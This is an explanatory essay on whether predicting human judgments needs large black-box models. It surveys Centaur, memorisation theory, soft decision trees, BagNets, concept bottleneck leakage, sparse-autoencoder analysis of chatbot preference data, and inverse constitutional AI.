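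Classic theories also fall short when people have to anticipate each other's choices. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games and found that a deep network predicted them more accurately than the leading theories did.

### Centaur, one network for many experiments

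Training a separate network for every task takes a lot of data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to avoid this with Centaur, a single model for any experiment that can be written out as text. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only a small added set, equal to 0.15 percent of the total.

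The test was to predict the choices of people whose data Centaur had not seen. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the psychological models the researchers chose for comparison. A model would score 0.44 if it gave every actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, and 0.56 if it gave each about 57 percent. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one experiment.

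The comparison gave Centaur an advantage that has little to do with complexity. Before each prediction, Centaur read everything the participant had done so far in the session, while the psychological models used one set of parameters for everybody. If one person always follows the most reliable adviser and another always follows the majority, Centaur can pick this up from their earlier choices, but a model with shared parameters has to compromise between them. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences between people.

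Binz and colleagues then used Centaur for scientific regret minimization on one small experiment. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time when their two ratings differed. Earlier researchers had considered three strategies, each of which amounts to a set of weights for the experts:

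- Counting approvals weights all four experts equally.
- Weighing by reliability uses 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.
- Following the best expert who distinguishes between the products uses 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that no combination of lesser experts can outvote a better one.

This time each readable model had parameters fitted to the individual participant. The researchers compared models by AIC (the Akaike information criterion), which is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability the model gives to all the observed choices. A lower AIC is better, and each extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 points.

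DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated a new strategy from the participants' data, which was to count approvals and use the best expert only to break ties. Its AIC was 181.7, better than the three original strategies but far worse than Centaur's 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted much better than this strategy did. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer approvals but the support of a better expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend that gives weight s to following the best expert and 1 − s to counting approvals. The AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

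Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two shortcuts rather than simply weighing and adding the ratings. But each shortcut is a weighted sum, so a blend of the two is also a weighted sum. With s = 0.5, for example, the experts' weights are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. So on this task a weighted sum with two adjustable numbers per person fitted as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. It also follows that the choices cannot show whether people blend shortcuts or weigh the experts' ratings. Hoffman's warning about the psychologists' formulas applies here too.

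In this case people still had to spot the pattern in the errors. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automates that step too, using a language model. Qwen3-32B received the current readable model's code and the choices that Centaur had predicted clearly better than that model did, then rewrote the code. The researchers ran this thirty times, ten from each of the three original strategies, with five rounds of revision per run. The resulting models had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best again reached 71.7. One of the best-scoring models gives extra weight to the most reliable expert, much like the blend the researchers had found by hand.

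The best of the thirty runs may have scored well partly by luck, because the same participants' choices were used to guide the revisions and to score the results. The average score is a better estimate of what one run would achieve. The search was also easy, because each product had four yes-or-no features and a good answer was close to the starting points.

### Does a model of human choices need 70 billion parameters?

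Predicting the choices of new people in familiar experiments does not seem to require a large model. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Centaur's data. They also varied the number of added parameters that training could change. With enough of these, a model of 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.513 on new participants, slightly better than the 0.524 of their own reproduction of Centaur (lower is better). These scores cover a different selection of experiments from the 0.44 above. Among the eight models they compared most closely, going from the smallest to the largest improved the score by about 0.02, while training on human choices improved it by 0.19 on average.

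Size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside the training data. There, the same eight models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the largest in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen beat the best model with no training on human choices. The extra parameters seem to mainly help a model apply what it has learned to a new kind of task.

The similar scores in familiar experiments may mean that the models are close to the noise ceiling. Oh and Gobet caution that the scores may instead reflect the limit of this training method. Either way, a network of 0.6 billion parameters is still a black box, so making the model a hundred times smaller doesn't help a reader understand how it works.

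### Prediction without explanation

Centaur's critics object to treating it as a step towards a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory has to propose mechanisms, which should rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but a network like Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing this as readily as data showing forgetting. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how people think. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions.

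*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether a good fit is evidence of human-like processes. The researchers gave other language models a description of a standard experiment on learning from rewards, without training them on it. These models fit nearly as well as Centaur, and some of the differences could have been due to chance. Centaur's fit is therefore weak evidence that it works as people do.

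Binz and colleagues had reported that, in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64 percent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 percent. This shows that the trained model is specific to people, but it does not answer the charge that Centaur could fit anything. Orr and colleagues argue that the same network could have learned the artificial player's behaviour if its training data had contained it.

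Other critics suspected that such models merely continue patterns in a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by removing parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, their models kept 84 percent of their advantage over guessing. But when Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing. So the models do use the information that participants had. Oh and Gobet agree that the models are not theories, but propose using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Scientific regret minimization requires only this from the network, because the readable model provides the explanation.

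The choice of comparison models matters more for whether accuracy requires complexity. Binz and colleagues describe their comparison models as the state of the art. Orr and colleagues reply that the comparison left out cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which are programs that spell out the steps of memory, attention and decision. If the comparison models are weak, outperforming them shows only that psychologists have not yet found a good readable model. In the product experiment, a few changes led to a better one.

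### When the features are given

In all three tasks where researchers refined a readable model against a black box, the readable model came within a point of the black box's accuracy or matched its fit. This is strong evidence that copying human choices doesn't always require a black box, at least when the features are supplied. It doesn't show that very short formulas are enough. The model in the product experiment needed two numbers per person, but the model of moral dilemmas used 211 weights to gain 1.2 points, and the model of gambles still contained two neural networks.

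A simple model can be almost as accurate as a complex one and still fail to capture how people judge. Human choices are noisy, and the 22-weight model trailed the network by only 1.2 points overall while being wrong by 40 points about some dilemmas. Whether those large errors matter depends on whether the user cares about the average case or about the people in those dilemmas.

The researchers had also identified the features of each case before giving it to a model. The Moral Machine's data recorded "girl", "doctor" and "dog" as separate counts, and the data on gambles listed payoffs and probabilities. The models therefore did not have to recognise a doctor in a photograph or work out from a paragraph who was at fault.

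## Why judging images and language seems to need large models

People can tell at a glance that a photograph shows a doctor, but nobody has written a rule that does the same from the pixels. Programmers tried for decades to write such rules by hand, with little success, and large neural networks now do these tasks well. This history suggests that judging images and language takes a large model, but it doesn't prove it, because a task that defeated programmers may still have a fairly short solution.

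### Rules that nobody can state

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He called such knowledge tacit and gave the example of picking out a familiar face among a million without being able to say how.

Tacit knowledge became a problem for engineers in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules gathered from specialists. The specialists could decide a case but often could not state the rule they had followed, and the rules they did state needed many exceptions. Gathering the rules took so long that engineers called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

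A rule may be short even if nobody can state it. One of Hoffman's judges misreported how much weight he gave several features, yet a weighted sum of nine features reproduced all the repeatable variation in his ratings. Tacit knowledge is a good reason to train a model on examples of people's judgments instead of interviewing them, but it doesn't show that the model must be large.

Polanyi also argued that applying a word to a thing is an act of recognition, which is more relevant to model size. For instance, the one-line rule that rewards leadership doesn't say how to recognise it, and defining leadership as "organised other people" still leaves us needing a way to recognise when someone has done that.

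### From pixels to features

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. Unlike a higher test score, which usually counts in an applicant's favour whatever else is in the file, a brighter pixel has no fixed meaning. It may be evidence of a doctor if it is part of a white coat and of nothing if it is part of a wall. If the camera moves slightly, nearly every number changes but the answer stays the same. A weighted sum of pixels therefore fails for the reason given earlier, that the direction of each feature's effect depends on the other features.

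Neural networks process images in layers. The early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones respond to combinations such as fur or an eye, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of the evidence for each answer. The middle layers are hard to interpret. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, point out that the effect of any one unit there depends on the activity of all the other units in its layer, so studying a unit alone can't reveal its role.

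Text starts much closer to usable features than images do. In most reviews, the word "terrible" predicts a lower product rating, though context can reverse the effect, as in "not terrible".

### Rare cases

Pictures of birds show thousands of species from many angles, in flight or half hidden by leaves. Most of these combinations are rare, but together they make up a good part of all bird pictures. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out what these rare cases imply for an accurate model.

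He divides the data into subpopulations, such as owls seen from below, and assumes that a model often cannot predict the label of a subpopulation before it has seen an example. In a training set of n pictures, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Memorising the label of that one example is worthwhile if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all pictures, because more pictures like it will come, but almost useless if the subpopulation is far rarer. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the best policy is to memorise the labels of all such examples.

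Feldman shows that a model's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least τ for every single example it gets wrong, where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that did appear once. That is the share of future cases the model puts at risk by ignoring the example.

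His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training pictures, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. This makes τ about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the pictures are the only ones from their subpopulation. Multiplying 0.17 by 0.47 gives a loss of 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, a random guess is right one time in ten, which reduces the loss to about 7 points. The best possible model has an error rate of about 15 percent, so a model that ignores the exceptions has an error rate of about 22 percent.

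The same example gives a rough idea of how long an accurate model has to be. Seventeen percent of 50,000 is 8,500 exceptions. If nothing else in the data helps to predict their labels, storing those labels takes about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes, and the program must also be able to recognise each kind of case. A list of 8,500 exceptions would be as long as a book, so an accurate model may be too long for a person to read even if it is very small by engineering standards.

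Memorising an exception improves accuracy more when people agree on its label. When labels can be wrong, Feldman multiplies the accuracy lost from ignoring an example by the probability that its label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If 95 percent of people would give one answer and 5 percent the other, this margin is 0.9. If they split 55 to 45, it is 0.1, and memorising one person's answer helps a ninth as much. People rarely disagree about whether a clear picture shows a bird, so exceptions are worth memorising. This may partly explain why complex networks dominate vision and language but have made little difference on noisy problems, a pattern Rudin (2025) describes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

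### Do networks need to memorise?

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 classes. They measured how far a network had memorised a picture by how much more likely it was to label the picture correctly after training with it than after training without it. Retraining without each picture in turn would have taken far too long, so they trained 2,000 networks on random subsets, each containing 70 percent of the pictures, and compared the networks trained with a given picture to those trained without it.

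For about 32 percent of the pictures, the difference was at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed all of these from the training set, accuracy on new pictures fell by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. This supports the theory, since the memorised pictures included mislabelled ones and might have been expected to help less than average. For 1,462 test pictures, 2.9 percent of the total, training on a particular memorised picture made the networks noticeably more likely to give the correct label. In most of these cases, only one training picture had this effect.

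But the networks lost only 3.4 points of accuracy when trained without nearly a third of their data, including the oddest examples. So on ImageNet, the last few points of accuracy seem to come from rare cases, and most of the rest seems to come from patterns shared by many pictures.

More recent results are mixed. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training picture a random extra label and trained an added output layer to predict it from the network's internal activity. The layer can do this only if that activity identifies individual pictures. For an ImageNet network, it eventually got about 70 percent of the random labels right. The researchers then penalised the network for making these predictions possible. Accuracy on new ImageNet pictures rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5 percent, but accuracy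 fell on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection of tiny pictures. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising helps when a data set has too few examples of some kinds of case and does harm otherwise.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network that has memorised rare features separately can sometimes handle them in combination, a possible benefit that Feldman's model leaves out. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to more typical data sets.

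### A decision tree that reads digits

If images really do require large models, readable models should do badly on them. Frosst and Hinton tried this in 2017 with handwritten digits, one of the easiest image tasks. Their model was a soft decision tree. An ordinary decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single features, but a single pixel says little about a digit, so each question in the soft tree is a weighted sum of all the pixels. The probability of taking the right-hand branch at question i is

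pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)),

where x is the image, wᵢ holds one weight per pixel, bᵢ is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A larger β makes the choice more decisive. At the end of each path is a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the model uses the set at the end of the most probable path.

Frosst and Hinton trained two decision trees to recognize digits, one on the correct labels and the other on a mixture of those labels and a neural network's predictions. The predictions carry extra information, such as that a particular 3 looks somewhat like an 8. The first tree classified 94.45 percent of new digits correctly, the second 96.76 percent and the network 99.21 percent. Adding the network's predictions closed about half of the gap, but the second tree still made about four times as many errors as the network.

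The tree is also harder to read than it sounds. Each digit goes through eight tests, and each test has 784 weights, one per pixel, so explaining one answer involves 6,272 of the tree's roughly 200,000 weights. A person can view each test's weights as a picture, and some of these pictures make sense. For example, one test that separates 3s from 8s depends on the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Averaging over all paths would have made the tree slightly more accurate, but explaining any answer would then have involved every test in the tree.

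On another task, recognising capital letters, the tree received ready-made measurements of each letter instead of pixels. The networks it copied reached 95.9 percent accuracy as a group, but the tree reached only 81.0 percent. So a readable model can be much less accurate even when the features are given, at least if it is this kind of tree and the answers contain little noise.

Researchers have since looked for better ways to extract trees from networks. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses a network's internal activity as well as its outputs, and proves that it runs faster than the best known methods of learning a tree from data. The proof assumes that the network contains the steps of the tree in a simple form. Even a faster algorithm cannot find a small tree that does the task if none exists.

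### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge's BagNets, described in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), use a deep network to recognize details, and only the final step of combining the patch scores is readable. A BagNet cuts a photograph into small overlapping patches, and the network scores each patch separately for all 1,000 classes. The model then averages each class's scores over the patches and ranks the classes by their averages.

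Because the patches do not interact, anyone can see exactly how much each contributed. The model also ignores where the patches are, so five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence of a bicycle than one complete bicycle.

The model's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6 percent of photographs with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5 percent with patches of 17 by 17 pixels. VGG-16, a well-known network that can combine information from the whole image, reached 90.1 percent. Combining distant parts of a picture therefore added only a few points over the larger patches, at least by this lenient measure.

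The readable sum revealed some strange reasons for correct answers. The patches that counted most for the tench, a large fish, often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The model also treated text as strong evidence of a book jacket, so it mistook a miniskirt for a book jacket in a photograph with prominent lettering. A model can copy people's labels without judging photographs as they do. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images to preserve local texture but destroy the overall shapes, VGG-16 still reached 79.4 percent accuracy, while people found the task much harder.

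But it still takes a deep network to recognise the fingers. A BagNet computes 2,048 features for every patch, and no one can follow how. It is also slower than the standard network it was based on, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570. The experiment simplified how evidence is combined, but not how features are extracted from pixels.

These results are also from an earlier generation of image models. Even in 2019, networks deeper and more accurate than VGG-16 showed stronger interactions between distant parts of a picture. Many leading image models since then have been transformers, which can combine information from the whole picture in every layer, so a sum over patches may describe them less well.

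### Guessing the stars from a review

Readable models have done better with text. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) tried to infer each Amazon review's star rating from its text. They used 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories, split equally among ratings of one to five stars, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

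The simplest model, VADER, scores a text with a fixed list of emotional words and a few rules. Logistic regression gives each word in the reviews a weight and adds up the weights to choose a rating. A small neural network used the same word data. The largest model was BERT, a language model with 184 million parameters that others had already trained to rate product reviews.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Range over the four categories (%) |
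|---|---|---|
| VADER word list | 28.4 | 24.9–31.9 |
| Logistic regression on words | 50.5 | 48.1–53.8 |
| Neural network on words | 50.8 | 48.1–54.6 |
| BERT | 54.6 | 53.5–55.8 |
| Logistic regression on words and BERT's rating | 55.4 | 53.7–59.0 |

Learned word weights came within about four points of BERT, and a neural network did almost no better than a plain sum of the weights for the same words. VADER's poor result is weak evidence about simple models, because its makers designed it for social media and Atrey and colleagues only rescaled its score to the range from one to five.

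The small gap may partly reflect noise. *Seeing stars*, an earlier paper on the same kind of task, lists reasons why a text may not determine its rating. An understated writer's high praise can look lukewarm, people use fine-grained scales inconsistently, and some ratings have reasons that the review never mentions. No one knows the highest accuracy this noise allows on the Amazon reviews. BERT is close to that limit if it is near 60 percent, but all of these models fall well short of it if it is near 80 percent.

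Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally improves as interpretability falls, though with many exceptions. Their interpretability score combines the opinions of 20 experts with parameter counts that are doubtful. They give logistic regression 3 parameters and the neural network 67,845, which are the right numbers for models with only two inputs. A model with a weight for every word has thousands of inputs. A person can check whether any one weight makes sense, but could hardly keep them all in mind.

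### Moral judgments without a list of features

The review study worked partly because words like "terrible" are good features by themselves. Moral judgments of situations described in ordinary language are harder. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on about 1.7 million human moral judgments. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

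The last two descriptions differ by one word. A weighted sum of words could handle this pair by giving "save" a positive weight and "please" a negative one, but then "saving money by firing a sick employee" would score higher than it should. The judgment depends on who is being saved, from what and at whose expense. Agrawal and colleagues could add a rule that favours humans over animals because the Moral Machine's data already recorded which was which. With free text, a programmer who wants to add a rule about saving lives first needs a program that can detect when a life is at stake. There is also no complete list of what else might matter.

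People who checked Delphi's answers accepted up to 92.1 percent of them. GPT-3, a much larger language model with 175 billion parameters, reached 52.3 percent without training on the moral judgments. So size alone was not enough, and the training data mattered a great deal. Delphi's success shows that 11 billion parameters were enough for this level of accuracy, but not that the task needs that many.

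### Size is an upper bound

The size of every successful large model is likewise only an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for the task.

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Ba and Caruana compared shallow and deep networks at recognising speech sounds. A shallow network, with a single layer between input and output, had an error rate of 23.1 percent, while a deeper network of about the same size (12 million parameters) had an error rate of 21.9 percent. They then trained a shallow network of the same size to reproduce the outputs of a group of more accurate deep networks, a method now known as distillation, and it had an error rate of 21.6 percent. The shallow network could therefore represent a better solution than ordinary training had found. The group of deep networks it copied was still more accurate, with an error rate of 18.5 percent.

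Since then, models have needed fewer and fewer parameters to reach a given level of performance. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the smallest model that scored above 60 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In 2022 it was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and in 2024 it was Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. The 0.6-billion-parameter model with which Oh and Gobet matched Centaur in 2026 is another example.

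Small models that match large ones on average may still do worse on unusual cases. Feldman's theory predicts this because a compressed model has less room for exceptions, and he argues that this hurts less common groups most. Oh and Gobet's results are at least consistent with the prediction, since model size mattered much more on experiments unlike those in the training data.

### Small enough to run, small enough to read

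Phi-3-mini is small enough to run on a phone, but reading its weights aloud at one per second would take 120 years. PaLM has 142 times as many weights as Phi-3-mini, which in turn has 18 million times as many as the readable model of moral dilemmas, which has 211. So although progress in shrinking models is good evidence that the old ones were larger than necessary, it is weak evidence that a readable one exists.

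Gambhir and colleagues start from the axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical scientific models only in size. If so, a model small enough to run efficiently would, in principle, only need to be made much smaller to become readable. But they also distinguish following a model's structure from connecting it with what people know about the subject. A person can inspect the filters in an image network, for instance, without being able to relate them to anything meaningful. The soft decision tree has the same problem wherever a set of pixel weights doesn't look like part of a digit.

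No one has proved that recognising a doctor or judging a moral situation requires a model too long to read. Feldman's exceptions suggest that when a task has many rare cases and little noise, the most accurate models will be that long. A shorter model might still handle the common cases well, but it would need features such as "white coat" or "a life is at stake", and so far only large models compute those reliably from raw images and text. BagNets suggest a compromise in which a large model extracts the features and a person can follow how they are combined, provided people can name the features.

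## Short readable rules built on features from a large model

In this compromise, a large model scores each case on a list of concepts, and a short formula or a list of written principles turns the scores into a decision. For example, Lira and colleagues trained networks to score admissions essays on seven qualities, and a weighted sum of those scores could decide the outcome. An applicant could then learn that a low leadership score took half a point off her total, but not why the network gave her that score.

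### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described a general version of this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The model computes f(g(x)), where x is the raw image or text, g is a large network that predicts the concepts, and f predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Each training example must be labeled with the correct concepts as well as the correct answer.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays, which radiologists grade for the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. Their model first predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then used these to predict the grade. They also trained a model to identify birds in 11,788 photographs through attributes such as wing colour. On both tasks, the models were about as accurate as networks that predict the answer directly from the image. A radiologist who sees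 that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that concept and have the model recompute the grade. Such corrections raised accuracy significantly.

Both tasks suit the design because experts already had a list of concepts that largely determines the answer. In the bird data, all training pictures of a species shared the same concept labels, so the labels nearly identified the species. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that a bottleneck may be less accurate than a black box when the answer depends strongly on concepts that nobody has named.

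### When a concept score carries more than its name

Concept scores are usually decimals, so they can carry information beyond the concept itself. Suppose officers favour applicants who show leadership and come from an elite school, but the only concept on the list is leadership. A network could score essays that show leadership at 0.9 if they mention an elite school and at 0.8 if they don't. Both scores count as a "yes", so the network's leadership labels are perfectly accurate. But if f admits everyone above 0.85, admission for applicants who show leadership depends on whether they mention an elite school, even though leadership is the only concept in the explanation.

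*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as the concept layer passing on information about the answer that the concept labels do not contain. In the notation of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

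Leakage can occur even when the two stages are trained separately. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) showed it in jointly trained models, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) later showed it in models that learn the concepts first. A network trained without the answers can still be more confident about some pictures than others, and its confidence may depend on details that help predict the answer. Rounding every score to yes or no would remove most of this information, but it would also remove any real uncertainty.

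One test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. Shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* used this test and another, and found no leakage in its own design but strong leakage in one that learns concepts without human labels.

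A model can have a low leakage score because its concepts play no part in its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, the extra information about the answer that the concepts carry, in four designs. The original kind of bottleneck scored 0.052, and the leakiest design scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

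*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is worth having, since restricting a model to the named concepts can make it substantially less accurate. If so, a bottleneck that matches a black box may owe part of its accuracy to leakage, and a comparison that ignores this understates how much accuracy a model would lose by using only the named concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

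Labelling concepts is expensive, and people can only label concepts they have thought of. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without labels. It is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a large dictionary. In the version that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, x is the list of numbers that a language model computes internally for a text, and

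z = TopK(W₁(x − b)),

x̂ = W₂z + b.

The weights W₁ turn x into one score per feature, and TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each feature also has a fixed pattern of numbers, stored in W₂. The autoencoder rebuilds x by adding up the patterns of the active features in proportion to their scores, plus a constant b. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖²,

the squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.

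In the largest model that Zhang and colleagues built, x has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any text. With so few active at a time, the autoencoder does best when each feature captures something that tends to occur as a unit, such as advice about committing a crime. The objective doesn't refer to meaning, so a person or another language model has to name each feature afterwards by reading texts that activate it, and some features have no clear name.

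### What people reward in chatbot answers

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. They usually fit a reward model to these choices, a judgment model that gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is normally a black box. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used small sparse autoencoders to find out what such choices reward. Their method has three steps:

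1. Find out how the answers differ. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A positive value means that the first answer has more of some property, and a negative value means that the second does.
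2. Name the differences. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what sets the answers apart, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then uses the description to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs has more of the property. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate reliably with its values.
3. Estimate how each feature affects people's choices. The probability that the first answer wins is σ(α + βz + γℓ), where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length and σ is the squeezing function from the soft decision tree. The researchers convert β into a change in the answer's chance of winning.

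They applied the method to seven data sets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. On five of these, they compared a weighted sum of the features with a black-box reward model of 3 billion parameters. The share of signal in the table is the readable model's improvement over an AUC of 0.5, divided by the black box's improvement.

| Data set | Features kept | AUC, readable model | AUC, black box | Share of signal (%) |
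|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93 |
| PRISM | 23 | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70 |
| Reddit | 25 | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The average share is 67 percent. It appears to include all 32 features, so those that passed the naming test may recover somewhat less.

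The short list of features is not the main reason for the loss. A weighted sum of all 1,536 embedding differences recovered only 77 percent of the signal on average, and enlarging the dictionary from 32 features to 128 did not improve prediction. Part of the missing signal may come from how well an answer fits its prompt, which the readable model does not measure. Adding prompt-answer interactions to the embedding model raised its AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

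The most surprising preference came from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that data set. In the examples where this feature was strongest, one chatbot had typically been right to refuse a toxic request, but the visitor had voted for the other's unsafe answer. A black-box reward model would have learned the same preference without anyone noticing. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would score 25 percent), and the model's other abilities did not decline.

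Readers can still misinterpret a readable weight. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that people disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to what they had asked. One person asked what to wear to a formal event and was told to rent or buy second-hand. A reader who took the weight as hostility to environmentalism would probably mispredict people's choices on questions about the environment.

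An average weight can also hide disagreement. Writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of participants preferred paragraphs.

Some participants had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60 percent of 5,000 such explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active for that pair, while 33 percent mentioned at least one of four inactive features drawn at random. The features therefore overlap with the reasons people give, though those reasons may be inaccurate.

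### Compressing choices into written principles

The readable part can also be a list of instructions. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers according to written principles, known as a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from people's choices between pairs of answers to the principles. For each choice, a language model proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. The language model then applies each principle to every pair, and the researchers rank each principle by the number of choices it gets right minus the number it gets wrong. The best few, typically five, become the constitution.

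The researchers tested each constitution by having a language model use it to choose between answers in new pairs. They used AlpacaEval, a data set in which four people judged each pair, and measured how often the model reproduced the majority's choice. They also ran the experiment with every choice reversed. The table gives the percentage of choices reproduced, averaged over six runs with 65 test pairs each.

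| Choices | Language model | With principles (%) | Without principles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| Original | GPT-3.5 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| Reversed | GPT-4o | 66.4 | 26.9 |
| Reversed | GPT-3.5 | 39.5 | 35.9 |

On the original choices, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the principles than without them. It had already learned in training what people tend to prefer, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the principles made it ignore finer considerations. Its score of 68.5 percent is therefore little evidence that the principles explain the choices.

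The reversed choices are a better test, because GPT-4o's unaided answers are mostly wrong there. The principles raised its score by almost 40 points, so they contained information about the choices. But reversing GPT-4o's unaided answers would have scored 72.3 percent, so knowing only that the choices were reversed would have helped more than the principles did.

GPT-3.5 barely improved when given the same principles for the reversed choices. The verdict depends on the model as well as the constitution, since a phrase such as "more polite" leaves much open to interpretation. A person can therefore read every principle and still not know how the model will apply them to a particular pair.

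Findeis and colleagues also warn that quite different constitutions can reproduce the choices equally well, so a principle that fits the choices, like one of Hoffman's formulas, may not be one that anybody followed. They accept that reducing the choices to a few principles loses information, and say that a black-box reward model may be preferable when accuracy is critical.

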